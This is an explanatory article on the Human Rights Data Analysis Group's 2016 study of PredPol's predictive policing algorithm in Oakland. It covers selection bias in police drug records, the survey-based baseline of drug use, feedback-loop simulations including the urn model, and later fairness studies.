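# "To predict and serve?": the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's 2016 study of predictive policing in Oakland

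## Predictive policing and the paper's claim

Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (October 2016) is a short article about predictive policing, the use of statistical models of past police data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. They ran a forecasting algorithm published by the US company PredPol on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. They compared the places it selected for extra patrols with an estimate of where the city's drug users live, based on a public health survey and census data. The algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, as Lum wrote in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), because police had already recorded most drug crime there. The estimate showed drug use throughout the city. In a further simulation, extra patrols found extra crime wherever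 the algorithm sent them, and its forecasts became even more concentrated on the same places. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software repeats the bias in police records and can amplify it.

### The authors and the magazine

Lum was then lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a San Francisco non-profit that analyses data on human rights violations for truth commissions, international tribunals and human rights organisations. She led its project on policing in the United States, according to *Predictive policing bias in bias out*, Data & Society's notice for one of her talks. Isaac was a doctoral candidate in political science at Michigan State University and a research consultant for HRDAG. He later joined the AI company DeepMind.

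HRDAG's study of drug patrols in Oakland deals with the same statistical problem as its work counting war dead. Nobody has a complete list of the killings in a war, only records of those that somebody noticed, dared to report and wrote down. In *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict* (2014), Price and Ball, then HRDAG's director of research and executive director, gave the example of a country where nearly every killing in the cities is recorded but few in the countryside are. An analyst who counts only the records will conclude that the violence is mostly urban. This error is called selection bias, and it arises when the recorded cases are not representative of all cases.

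Price and Ball's Syrian data show how easily incomplete records can mislead. Four organisations kept lists of people killed in the governorate of Tartus, and all four peak in May 2013, the month of an alleged massacre in the town of Banias. Three of the lists contain little violence before or after. The fourth shows killings rising month after month for a year beforehand. With only the first three lists, an analyst would have taken the May killings for an isolated event in a fairly quiet province, and aid agencies might have planned accordingly. Price and Ball stressed that by "bias" they meant a measurable gap between the record and reality, not a judgement of the people who keep the record. Lum and Isaac used the word in the same way about police data, which can be biased even if the officers who record it are not prejudiced.

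The article appeared in *Significance*, which the Royal Statistical Society and the American Statistical Association publish jointly. Scientific American's *Get Published*, a call for contributors, described *Significance* as a general interest magazine whose articles are not peer reviewed. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum explained that she and Isaac had simplified their description of the data because they had a strict word limit and were writing for readers who might not know criminal justice data. Some of the later dispute about the paper stems from this simplification. For example, readers asked whether the result still held given that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum explained that the Oakland data also consisted of crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest.

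### What police departments were buying

Place-based predictive policing grew out of an old observation in criminology that crime clusters in particular places. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) that the idea of using an algorithm to forecast those clusters dates from around 2009. Promoters presented predictive policing as an objective, data-driven method that would help departments manage officers and answer complaints about racial justice. Officers were usually meant to use a forecast to deter crime, by patrolling the place or leaving a police car there.

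PredPol was the best-known product. Upturn, a US research and advocacy group, described how it worked, drawing on an earlier account by the RAND Corporation. The software lays a grid over the city and estimates a background rate for each cell, the usual pace of new crimes there. A new crime raises the cell's expected rate, and the increase fades as time passes without another. The method comes from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. Officers saw a map marked with boxes 500 feet on a side, and the 20 highest-ranked were available for directed patrol.

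Almost 60 departments used PredPol by 2015, according to a *Forbes* report that Upturn cited. Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern* found that at least 20 of the 50 largest US police forces had used a predictive system and at least 11 more were exploring one, counting all vendors and both kinds of forecasting. Most vendors kept their methods secret, but PredPol had published its algorithm in a peer-reviewed journal. Outsiders could run the algorithm only because it was published, and Lum thanked the company's researchers for publishing it.

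Person-based systems identify people instead of places. The paper opens with one of these, the Chicago Police Department's "heat list", formally the Strategic Subjects List. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood's *Predictions put into practice* (2016) describes a 2013 pilot in which the department listed the people it estimated to be at highest risk of gun violence and referred them to local police. The list later grew to almost 400,000 people, by Upturn's count. A person on such a list may attract police attention anywhere in the city, whereas a flagged grid cell exposes everyone who lives in it or passes through. Both kinds of system rely on police data, so the same worry about that data applies to both, but the Oakland analysis covers only places and does not measure how well Chicago chose the people on its list.

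PredPol's software used only the type, location and time of past crimes, with no information about anyone's race, income or identity. The company said that leaving out race data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" associated with other models, as The Markup (2021) reported, and its founders called the system race-neutral. According to Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), PredPol's researchers also held that adding census data or other fixed features of a neighbourhood could itself introduce bias, so a model using crime records alone was safer.

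The claim is true of the model's inputs. A model with no race variable cannot treat two grid cells with identical data differently because of who lives in them. But if police have spent more time in one cell, its record is longer, and in a city where neighbourhoods differ by race, the length of the record can carry much of the information about race that the designers left out. Whether this happens depends on how police records come about.

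On 31 August 2016, less than six weeks before the article came out, a coalition of 17 civil rights organisations said in the ACLU's *Predictive Policing Today* (2016) that departments were using these tools mainly to concentrate enforcement further in communities that were already over-policed. Lum and Isaac put this general accusation in a form that could be tested with data.

### Why police records are not a sample of crime

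*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) divides the crimes in a police database into reported and discovered incidents. A reported incident is one that a victim or witness tells the police about, for instance by calling 911. A discovered incident is one that officers observe themselves and record. The proportions differ by offence. Burglary usually has a victim who may call the police, while drug possession usually does not, so police learn about a larger share of drug possession through what officers find themselves.

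The crimes police discover depend on where officers patrol. Suppose that two areas, A and B, each have 100 crimes in a month, and residents report 30 in each. Police patrol A three times as heavily as B, and officers discover 30 of the unreported crimes in A and 10 in B. The database now holds 60 crimes for A and 40 for B. If it is read as a measure of crime, A will seem 50% more dangerous than B, though the two are equal. For an offence that nobody reports, the same patrols would produce 30 records in A and 10 in B, and A would seem three times as dangerous. Price and Ball call the share of events that are recorded the coverage rate. Here it is 60% in A and 40% in B, and comparing raw counts is only sound when the two rates are the same.

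Reported incidents have a different problem, because many victims never call the police. Isaac cites an analysis of the US national crime victimisation survey for 1973 to 2005, in which victims had reported only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. Non-white victims and male victims were much less likely to report. Such differences can distort a forecast, whereas equally low reporting everywhere would not. Isaac also describes a study of 26 large American cities in which the likelihood of a report rose with the size of the police force, so the two routes into the database are not fully independent.

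Unequal reporting can push the record in the opposite direction from unequal patrol. If the residents of A distrust the police and report 10 crimes instead of 30, the database will hold 40 crimes for each area and will look fair by coincidence. The existence of these mechanisms therefore does not show that records exaggerate crime in poor or minority neighbourhoods. Establishing that requires measurement, and the answer may differ between drug possession and burglary.

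Officers and their commanders also decide which offences to pursue. The clearest case in Isaac's dissertation is the possession of marijuana in public in New York City. After the police department turned to "quality-of-life" enforcement, meaning close attention to minor offences, arrests on this charge rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. The focus of enforcement also moved from transit stations and the tourist areas near lower Manhattan to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens, and the highest proportion of arrests fell in mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Public marijuana smoking is unlikely to have grown 21-fold in nine years and shifted to different neighbourhoods at the same time. A forecasting model given only the arrest counts could not distinguish a change in policy from a change in smokers' behaviour.

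### The argument in four claims

Lum and Isaac's argument runs together several propositions that need different kinds of evidence. Separated, they are these:

1. Police records are unrepresentative. Crimes in some neighbourhoods are more likely to enter the database than crimes in others.
2. The algorithm reproduces that pattern. It forecasts most crime where police have recorded most crime, whether or not most crime happens there.
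3. Acting on the forecasts makes the pattern stronger. Patrols go to the targeted cells, record more crime there, and those records feed the next forecasts.
4. The result applies to any model trained on police records that nobody has adjusted for their gaps, and not just to PredPol or to drug crime.

Whether police records are unrepresentative is a factual question about a given city and offence. Testing it requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police, and for most offences no such measure exists at the neighbourhood level. Lum explained in the HRDAG answers that she chose drug crime because public health surveys ask people about their drug use whether or not an officer has ever stopped them.

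The algorithm reproduces the pattern largely because of how it is designed. Ensign and colleagues point out that PredPol uses only data on incidents, reported or discovered, and so can only predict where more incidents will enter the record. A department then sends its extra patrols to the highest-ranked cells rather than spreading them in proportion to the forecasts. In the example above, a department with one spare patrol car would send it to A every day because of a 60 to 40 difference that its own earlier patrols had created. Isaac and Lum (2016) made a similar point in slides also titled *To Predict and Serve?*, writing that predictive policing reproduces existing biases "in a much more precise and targeted way".

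The claim of amplification also depends on officers recording more crime where they spend more time. According to the slides, targeted policing will magnify the bias *if* it leads to more arrests. Vendors were selling the opposite effect, deterrence. A patrol car that deters crime might reduce the crime recorded in a cell and lower its next forecast, so the direction of the loop depends on which effect is larger. This part of the argument does not, however, depend on the accuracy of the estimate of where Oakland's drug users live. Lum argued in the HRDAG answers that even a representative set of records would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the forecasts and found additional crime.

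Lum's broadest claim was that any reasonable machine learning model would have made very similar predictions from the same data, because the fault lies in how the data was produced. This is the claim that a single test in one city is least able to establish, and she defended it mainly by reasoning. She limited it to models that do not correct for the fault. PredPol (2019) contested the claim, maintaining that the information it uses comes directly from the victims of crime. If so, its inputs would be reported incidents, unaffected by where police patrol. Lum had answered a version of this objection in 2016, pointing out that neighbourhoods differ in how readily people report crime as well as in how closely police watch them. Even if the records came only from victims, a street whose residents do not call the police would still look safer than it is.

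## Drug arrests, drug use and the algorithm's choices in Oakland

Lum and Isaac compared Oakland's drug records with the National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH), a US government household survey that asks people aged 12 or older about their drug use. In *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, a 2018 reply to critics published in The Appeal, they noted that such a comparison is harder to make for property or violent crime.

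Police records are also likely to be worst for drug crime, because so few people report it. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company did not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Oakland's drug records can therefore show how large the distortion may become, but they are weak evidence about burglary.

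### Estimating where drug users live

A national survey reaches too few people in any one city to map drug use block by block. Lum and Isaac therefore used a synthetic population, a list of imaginary residents built from census data to match Oakland's demographics in each part of the city. Researchers who model epidemics use such lists to simulate how a disease spreads through households.

The estimate took three steps:

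1. Lum and Isaac used the 2011 NSDUH to build a model of who uses drugs. As Johnson, McKenzie and Wong explain in *Predictive Policing*, it predicts the probability that a person has used an illicit drug in the past month from that person's demographic characteristics.
2. They applied the model to the synthetic residents of Oakland, which gave each a probability of drug use.
3. They divided the city into cells of 150 by 150 metres and added up the probabilities of everyone living in each cell. The total is the expected number of drug users there.

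To illustrate the sum with invented numbers, suppose a cell has 100 residents and age is the only characteristic in the model. Thirty residents are young adults with a 20% probability of drug use, 50 are middle-aged with a 10% probability, and 20 are older with a 5% probability. The cell has 6 + 5 + 1 = 12 expected users. If half of the young adults were middle-aged instead, the total would fall only to 10.5. If the cell had 200 residents with the original mix of ages, the total would double to 24.

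Isaac writes that the estimated rate of drug use is fairly uniform across Oakland, so the number of users in each cell of the map depends mainly on how many people live there. The map shows estimated users throughout the city, with higher numbers along International Boulevard, a major thoroughfare.

### What the police had recorded

The drug crimes that police recorded in 2010 cluster in West Oakland and in Fruitvale, around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, predominantly Black neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than other Oakland neighbourhoods. The same report stated that white people use illicit drugs at higher rates than minorities, but the Oakland estimate showed roughly equal drug use across racial groups, as Science News reported in *Data-driven crime prediction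 fails to erase human bias*.

Ensign and colleagues later used Lum and Isaac's data and code in their own work on feedback loops. Their figures for three regions of Oakland allow a direct comparison:

| Region | Recorded drug incidents | Estimated daily drug use |
|---|---|---|
| First | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second | 379 | 2.82 |
| Third | 7 | 2.36 |

The first region has 87 times as many recorded incidents as the third, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. The police records put the three regions in the right order but greatly exaggerate the differences between them.

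The figures also help reconcile two seemingly conflicting descriptions of the result. Lum (2017), in *Societal Consequences of Biased Data in Predictive Policing*, told a scientific meeting that drug use was no more common in the heavily policed areas than in affluent, white ones. Isaac reported more estimated users than usual along International Boulevard. Lum meant the share of residents who use drugs, while Isaac meant the number of users in each cell, which is higher where more people live.

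The data labelled "drug arrests" on the published map were crime reports, as Lum explained in 2016. The label has caused some confusion. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) still described the Oakland data as drug arrests and contrasted them with the reports from the public that most place-based systems use. Brantingham and Mohler were two of the algorithm's developers. Members of OpenOakland, a local volunteer group, had collected the crime reports from the police department and made them public. The reports went back to 2007, and Lum and Isaac used those from 2010 and 2011 to match the dates of the census data and the drug survey.

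According to HRDAG, about 65% of the incidents concerned possession. Officers probably discovered most of these incidents themselves, whether or not they made an arrest. The Oakland data are therefore not a record of what the public reported, even though "crime reports" is a more accurate label for them than "arrests".

Lum also answered readers who thought crime reports would have given a different result. For that to be true, she argued, police would have to know about drug crime equally well everywhere and then make arrests only in poor and minority neighbourhoods. This overstates what her critics needed to believe, because crime reports could be less distorted than arrests without being fully representative. But her critics would still have to explain how police would learn about drug possession in places where they rarely look for it.

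### How the algorithm scores a cell

The PredPol algorithm combines each cell's background rate with the fading effect of recent crimes. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, an account of a field trial in Los Angeles, give the formula for a cell's score:

λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- λ_n(t) is the score of cell n at time t, the rate at which the model expects new crimes there. With time in days, it is a number of crimes per day.
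- μ_n is the cell's background rate, which reflects how much crime police have recorded there over the long run.
- t_i is the time of an earlier crime in the cell, so t − t_i is the number of days since that crime.
- Σ means that the model adds up the term after it for every earlier crime in the cell.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off, according to the model.
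- ω determines how quickly this effect fades. A larger ω means a faster fade.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718, the base of the exponential function.

Suppose θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.5. Cell A has a background rate of 0.2 and had one crime a day ago. That crime adds 0.3 × 0.5 × e^(−0.5), or 0.091, so A scores 0.291. Cell B has a higher background rate, 0.25, but no recent crime, so it scores 0.25 and ranks below A. If nothing else happens, A's score falls to 0.255 on the second day after the crime and to 0.233, below B's, on the third.

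A third cell, where police had previously recorded almost nothing, would score barely above 0.15 immediately after a new crime, well below both A and B. One new incident can change the order of cells with similar histories but cannot move a cell with an almost empty record to the top of the list.

The crimes in the records aren't labelled as background or as aftershocks of earlier crimes, so the model estimates which are which using a procedure called expectation-maximisation. The procedure starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω and uses them to calculate the probability that each crime belongs to the background. It then uses those probabilities to revise the three values, and repeats both steps until the values settle. If another crime took place in cell A when the cell's score was 0.291, the probability that it belonged to the background would be 0.2 ÷ 0.291, or 69%. The remaining 31% would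 be the probability that it was an aftershock of the previous day's crime.

The formula uses only recorded crimes. It has no term for the hours officers spent in a cell or the share of crimes they noticed. If one cell has half as much drug crime as another but police notice four times as large a share of it, that cell will therefore score about twice as high on average.

### A year of forecasts

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. According to their slides, it used the previous six months of police records to predict which cells would have the most drug crime that day, and marked those cells for extra patrols. The forecast for 1 January relied on records from the second half of 2010, and by July the model used only records made in 2011. Mohler and colleagues had used a year of data but wrote that they had chosen that period subjectively, so using six months changes a setting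 rather than the method.

In this run Lum and Isaac left the police records exactly as they were. The imaginary patrols neither found new crimes nor deterred any, which isolates what the algorithm does with existing data. (A separate simulation added the crimes that extra patrols might discover.)

The algorithm flagged few cells, and their pattern closely resembled the map of recorded drug crime rather than the wider spread of estimated drug use. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Poorer residents would also have received more than richer ones. These figures describe where the extra patrols would have gone, not whom officers would have stopped or arrested.

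The 200-fold difference in drug arrests is between neighbourhoods. The difference between racial groups is only twofold because some white people live in the targeted neighbourhoods and many Black people live outside them. A twofold difference is therefore consistent with Lum's statement that patrols would have gone "almost exclusively" to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods.

These forecasts would have seemed accurate to a police department that checked them against its own database, because most new drug crimes in the records would have appeared where the old ones had. Lum told Science News that the algorithm "did exactly what we asked" by learning the patterns in the data.

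The run is good evidence that the algorithm reproduces the pattern in police records, but it is less clear how much of the racial difference comes from distortion in those records. Because extra patrols go only to the top of the ranking, even accurate data would favour the first region in Ensign and colleagues' figures (3.69) over the third (2.36). If Oakland's most crowded blocks are also poorer and less white than the rest of the city, some of the racial difference would remain even with perfect records. Running the same algorithm on artificial records, drawn evenly from all estimated drug users, would separate the effect of distorted records from the effect of sending patrols only to the top of the ranking.

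### Objections to the baseline

The comparison also depends on the estimate of where drug users live. One reason to doubt that estimate is that Lum and Isaac applied national patterns to one city. Their method assumes that a person in West Oakland is as likely to use drugs as a person with the same demographic characteristics anywhere else in the United States. If a neighbourhood has an unusually high rate of drug use for reasons those characteristics do not capture, such as a long-established drug market, the estimate will miss it. The even spread of drug use on the map is therefore partly a product of the method.

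Local survey results could reveal some errors in the national model's estimates. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, which runs the NSDUH, published combined results for the metropolitan area from 2005 to 2010 in *San Francisco-Oakland-Fremont, CA*. But these would mainly help to correct the overall level of drug use. If everyone in Oakland were twice as likely to use drugs as the national model predicts, every cell would have twice as many users, and the relative differences between cells would stay the same. An error could undermine the comparison with police records only if it differed between neighbourhoods.

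Likewise, people may not admit to using drugs, but if they all conceal it to the same degree, the relative numbers stay correct. General population surveys also did not include homeless people or people in institutions, according to a Physician's Weekly summary of research on drug use disorders. This omission could affect the Oakland comparison more than dishonesty does, because homeless people are likely to be concentrated in a few areas and to use drugs where officers can see them.

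A count of users also ignores how often each person uses drugs. The National Academies noted that many people use marijuana casually and irregularly, while most heroin users take it regularly and often. Someone who used marijuana once in the past month counts as one user, and so does someone who injected heroin every day. The daily heroin user commits many more offences and has many more chances to encounter police. If heavy users live disproportionately in West Oakland, the estimate understates drug crime there.

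Lum's longest reply was to the objection that the estimate places each user at home, although people also buy, carry and use drugs elsewhere. She argued that most drug use takes place indoors, in a private home or in a social setting such as a party or nightclub, partly because users want to avoid the police. She added that most of the Oakland incidents were for possession rather than selling, and that selling is less likely to happen near a person's home. She therefore considered a map of users' homes a reasonable proxy for the location of drug crime.

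Her reply is only partly convincing. A nightclub is indoors but may be several miles from the user's home. The two studies she cited for indoor use cover narrow groups (people who smoke marijuana in cigar wrappers and young women starting to use heroin), and neither measures how far from home people use drugs. Possession is also a broader offence than use. A person who smokes only at home still has to carry the drugs there, and an officer who finds them on the way will record the crime on the street. Busy commercial streets may therefore have more possession than the number of users living nearby would suggest.

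There is also a practical objection to treating all drug use alike, because patrols can deter dealing on a corner but can do little about drug use in private. A police commander could accept that drug use is equally common in rich and poor neighbourhoods and still send patrols to the places where it happens in public. That reasoning would defend a policy of policing public drug crime, but it would not make police records an accurate measure of all drug crime.

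These objections would have to explain a very large gap. For police records in the first and third of Ensign and colleagues' regions to be proportional to drug use, the estimate of relative use would have to be wrong by a factor of about 56. Drug selling alone cannot explain this. If possession made up 65% of incidents in the first region, as it did citywide, removing all other incidents would leave about 396 there, still 57 times the total of 7 in the third. Homelessness, heavy use and street possession could each reduce the gap further, and three regions cannot represent a whole city. Even so, it is hard to see how these factors could explain the whole gap without uneven policing. Lum also cited earlier research on arrests for drug dealing and on marijuana arrests in New York as evidence that police enforce drug laws more heavily in low-income neighbourhoods with many residents of colour.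 That research makes uneven enforcement in Oakland more plausible but does not measure its extent there.

If the baseline from the drug survey were badly wrong, Lum and Isaac would lose their evidence that Oakland's drug records are unrepresentative. They would also lose the support for Lum's conclusion, in HRDAG's summary, that the algorithm would have failed to find drug crime unknown to the police. The algorithm's choices would still closely match the police records, and Black residents would still have been about twice as exposed to targeted patrols as white residents, because neither finding depends on the survey. But without a reliable baseline, nobody could tell whether Black residents' exposure was out of proportion to the drug crime where they lived.

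## How predictions feed back into police records

The forecasts for 2011 used Oakland's police records without changes. Lum and Isaac then repeated the run, assuming that extra patrols would find more crime. They reasoned that officers may be under pressure to show results and may look for chances to make arrests while on patrol.

For each day of the year, the algorithm selected cells to target, and Lum and Isaac raised the number of crimes recorded in those cells by 20%. They included the added crimes in the data used for the following days' forecasts. To measure the effect, they divided the predicted crime rate in targeted cells by the predicted rate in all other cells, and compared this ratio with the one from the unaltered records. The two ratios diverged as the forecasts based on the altered records placed more and more of the city's drug crime in the targeted cells.

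Isaac later described the boost differently, as a 20% chance on any given day that police discover additional crimes in a targeted cell. The two descriptions may be equivalent. Most cells have at most one drug crime on a given day, and crimes are counted in whole numbers, so a simulation might add one crime for every five recorded. But if the 20% chance applied even to cells with no recorded crime that day, a cell targeted all year would gain about 73 crimes, and the feedback loop would be much stronger. The article's wording points to the weaker version, because a 20% increase adds nothing to a cell with no recorded crime.

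### How far a 20% boost can go

In a hypothetical example, police would ordinarily record 10 crimes each month in cell A and 9 in cell B. The algorithm targets A, and the 20% boost raises its count to 12, so the ratio between the cells rises from 1.11 to 1.33. The ratio stays at 1.33 in later months as long as the 20% applies to the 10 crimes police would otherwise have recorded. It would keep growing only if each boost applied to the previous month's boosted total, so that A went from 12 to 14.4 and then to 17.3.

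The article describes a boost to each day's newly recorded crimes, which corresponds to the version that levels off. That version is compatible with the widening gap Lum and Isaac found. Because the algorithm looked back six months, records from the simulation gradually replaced the original ones until July. The ratio would therefore rise for half a year, then settle at roughly 1.2 times its baseline. The article describes the rise but doesn't give its size.

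Even a limited boost can keep patrols in the area with less crime. If crime in B rose to 11, B would have more crime than A, but A would still rank first because its boosted count is 12.

Lum and Isaac's simulation is evidence of bounded amplification, in which the distortion grows to a certain size and stops. Their set-up could not produce a runaway loop, in which the distortion keeps growing until one area receives all the patrols, because cells without extra patrols kept every crime in their original records.

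### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues modelled the opposite extreme, in which an area that police do not visit adds nothing to the record. They imagined a city with two areas, A and B, and one officer. An urn holds one ball for every recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the area of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
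3. Add a ball of the same colour for each crime the officer finds.

In the model, the officer finds crime at the area's true rate and records it without prejudice or error, so the distortion comes only from where the officer goes.

Let x be the proportion of balls that belong to A, and let a and b be the crime rates of the two areas. The officer visits A with probability x, so A gains xa balls a day on average and B gains (1 − x)b. A's proportion of the urn rises whenever its share of the new balls is greater than x, which happens when this quantity is positive:

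xa − x[xa + (1 − x)b] = x(1 − x)(a − b)

If a is greater than b, the quantity is positive for every x between 0 and 1. The proportion therefore keeps rising towards 100%, however small the difference between the two areas.

Suppose the officer has an 11% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and a 10% chance on a visit to B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 52.4% of their time in A. If the urn starts half red and half black, 52.4% of the new balls will be red at first. But as the urn approaches that mixture, the officer visits A more often, and the red share of new balls rises to 54.8%. As the urn then moves towards 54.8% red, the red share of new balls rises further.

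"Runaway" refers to where this process ends, not its speed. The urn never loses a ball, so its mixture changes slowly. If A and B start with equal counts, A's proportion has reached only 65% by the time its count has grown a thousandfold and B's about 530-fold. A model that drops old records, as the PredPol algorithm did in Oakland, would change faster.

Ensign and colleagues applied the urn model to the first two of their Oakland regions, using the recorded drug incidents (609 and 379) as the starting counts and the estimates of daily drug use (3.69 and 2.82) as the crime rates. Patrols allocated in proportion to drug use would go to the first region 56.7% of the time. In the model, they eventually go there 100% of the time.

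This result differs in one respect from Lum and Isaac's account of old bias perpetuating itself, because the urn's final state depends on the crime rates and not on the starting counts. If the first region had started with 379 incidents and the second with 609, the first would still have ended up with every patrol, though only after a very long time. Past records determine the outcome only when the two rates are equal. The quantity in the formula is then zero, and the final mixture depends on the starting counts and early luck. Over the few years that a department might use such software, however, a lopsided starting record could easily matter more than a modest difference in crime.

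Ensign and colleagues also ran the PredPol algorithm itself and got noisier results than with the urn model. How the urn model behaves can be proved mathematically, but it leaves out the algorithm's fading increase in predicted crime after each incident and the many cells of a real city.

### What citizen reports change

Residents can report crimes wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose that these reports are accurate and enter the urn every day from both areas, at the same rates a and b. A then gains xa + a balls a day, and B gains (1 − x)b + b. The mixture is stable when A's share of the new balls equals x, which gives a quadratic equation:

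(a − b)x² + 2bx − a = 0

With Oakland's figures, the equation becomes 0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0, and x is 0.599. The first region receives about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%, which is a small error compared with receiving 100%.

The result depends on how many reports there are. Solving the same balance for other volumes of reports gives these long-run shares:

| Citizen reports per crime, relative to discoveries on a visit | First region's share of patrols |
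|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One tenth as many | 79% |
| Half as many | 63% |
| Equal | 60% |
| Ten times as many | 57% |

Drug possession belongs near the top of the table and burglary near the bottom. Ensign and colleagues concluded that reported incidents weaken the runaway effect but cannot remove it completely while discovered incidents also enter the data. In this model, a system that used only accurate reports would have no feedback loop. Brantingham and colleagues defended the algorithm on related grounds, writing that any loop in reported crime would send police towards places where citizens call for help. Unequal reporting would weaken both arguments.

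### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered incidents before they reach the forecasting model. The more likely the officer was to visit an area, the larger the share of its discoveries the department discards. In the two-area model, if the officer visits A with probability x, the department keeps a discovery in A with probability 1 − x and a discovery in B with probability x.

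Suppose the officer spends 90 days out of 100 in the first Oakland region and 10 in the second. At the estimated rates, the officer will find about 332 crimes in the first and 28 in the second, so the first appears to account for 92% of all crime. The department keeps a tenth of the 332, or 33, and nine tenths of the 28, or 25. The first region then accounts for 56.7% of the remaining incidents, its correct share.

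In general, A contributes x(1 − x)a incidents after the correction and B contributes x(1 − x)b. The visit probabilities cancel out, so the ratio of incidents is a/b, the ratio of the crime rates. A police department could apply this correction without seeing the vendor's code, because it changes only the input data.

The method has several requirements:

- The department must know which incidents officers discovered and which the public reported.
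- It must know how likely a patrol was to visit each area, so officers have to follow the forecasts or log where they actually went.
- A visit must reveal the same proportion of crime in every area. If drug use happens on the street in one region and behind closed doors in the other, the correction will leave that difference in the data.
- Every area must have some chance of a visit.

The last of these conflicts with how departments used the software. If extra patrols always go to the 20 highest-ranked cells, no correction can recover what those patrols would have found in the others. A department would have to send some patrols to places chosen partly at random, including places where the model predicts little crime. The correction also discards most of the genuine incidents, about 300 of 360 in the example above.

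### Whether the data or the model is at fault

Lum blamed the data rather than the choice of model. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argued that the choice of model can create a feedback loop even when the data is unbiased. The PredPol algorithm raises its predicted crime rate after each crime, and the increase fades over time. This reflects what criminologists call the near-repeat thesis. The thesis is wrong if crime is random, and criminologists have found support for it mainly in property crimes such as burglary.

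To test for this feedback, the study placed simulated crimes at random on a grid of 1,600 cells, so that no cell was more dangerous than another in the long run. Police recorded a baseline of 30% of crimes in every cell, and a larger share where the algorithm predicted more crime. Within 10 simulated days the cells had begun to separate into two groups, one with many recorded crimes and one with few, and by day 48 the separation was clear. Some cells had recorded slightly more crime by chance, which drew patrols, and the extra crimes those patrols recorded kept the predictions high.

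Two further tests make it hard to blame the model alone. When Chapman and colleagues removed the extra records that patrols generated, the algorithm correctly treated the random crimes as background and found no clusters. The two groups also did not form when they raised the basic recording rate and reduced the effect of patrols. They attributed the reinforcement to sending police where the algorithm predicted crime. The experiment is better evidence that a loop can start without historical bias, as it does in the urn model when crime rates are equal, than that this particular algorithm causes it.

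The strength of the feedback loop also depends on the amount of crime in the simulation. One version had 16,000 crimes a day, or 10 in each cell, far more than police could record on a real city block. With lower numbers based on British police records, the loop was weaker and the results were inconclusive.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) examined which assumptions drive the outcome. It simulated predictive policing under 105 combinations of three settings: how much crime police discover inside the predicted hotspots, how much they discover elsewhere, and the size of the hotspots. Across 2,304 runs, the average score for unfair allocation between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The allocation became less unfair as police discovered more crime outside the hotspots. That discovery rate explained about 69% of the variation in how much unfairness grew, while the rate inside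 the hotspots explained only about 5%.

This helps explain why Lum and Isaac's simulation has a limit and the basic urn model does not. In the altered Oakland records, crimes outside the targeted cells still entered the data in full, whereas in the urn model an unvisited area adds no data. A real department falls between the two because ordinary patrols and emergency calls continue outside the targeted cells. She and her colleagues did not check their simulations against a real deployment, so the percentages indicate which assumptions matter most but cannot be used as forecasts for a city.

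### Baltimore and the comparison with hot spots policing

The usual alternative to predictive software is hot spots policing, which uses simple maps or analysts' judgement to send patrols to places with many recent recorded crimes. It relies on the same records, so a police department that switched to it could still create the same feedback loop.

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, used 207,447 crimes recorded in Baltimore to compare the PredPol algorithm with two versions of a crime density map. One map used only the previous month of crimes, as hot spots policing often does. The other used a longer record, starting with a year of past crimes, to match the data that PredPol received.

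The simulation covered 300 days. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, two officers had a 75% chance, and so on. Only crimes that officers detected or residents reported entered the data for the next day. The researchers tested eight scenarios, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), whether residents reported crimes, and whether the simulation included all crimes or only aggravated assaults. They ran each one 20 times and averaged the results.

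PredPol detected the largest proportion of crimes on average in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in six scenarios, when the researchers measured police presence relative to crime, and in five when they measured police presence alone. But its fairness deteriorated more often than that of the maps:

| Measure of unfairness | PredPol: scenarios where it worsened | One-month map | Longer-record map |
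|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between individual neighbourhoods, relative to crime | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police presence relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police presence alone | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

PredPol's bias also grew faster on most measures, although the racial gap in police presence alone usually grew fastest with the one-month map. By the last day, the longer-record map was detecting the most crime in six scenarios. A department might therefore prefer PredPol to a density map after a few months but reach a different conclusion after several years.

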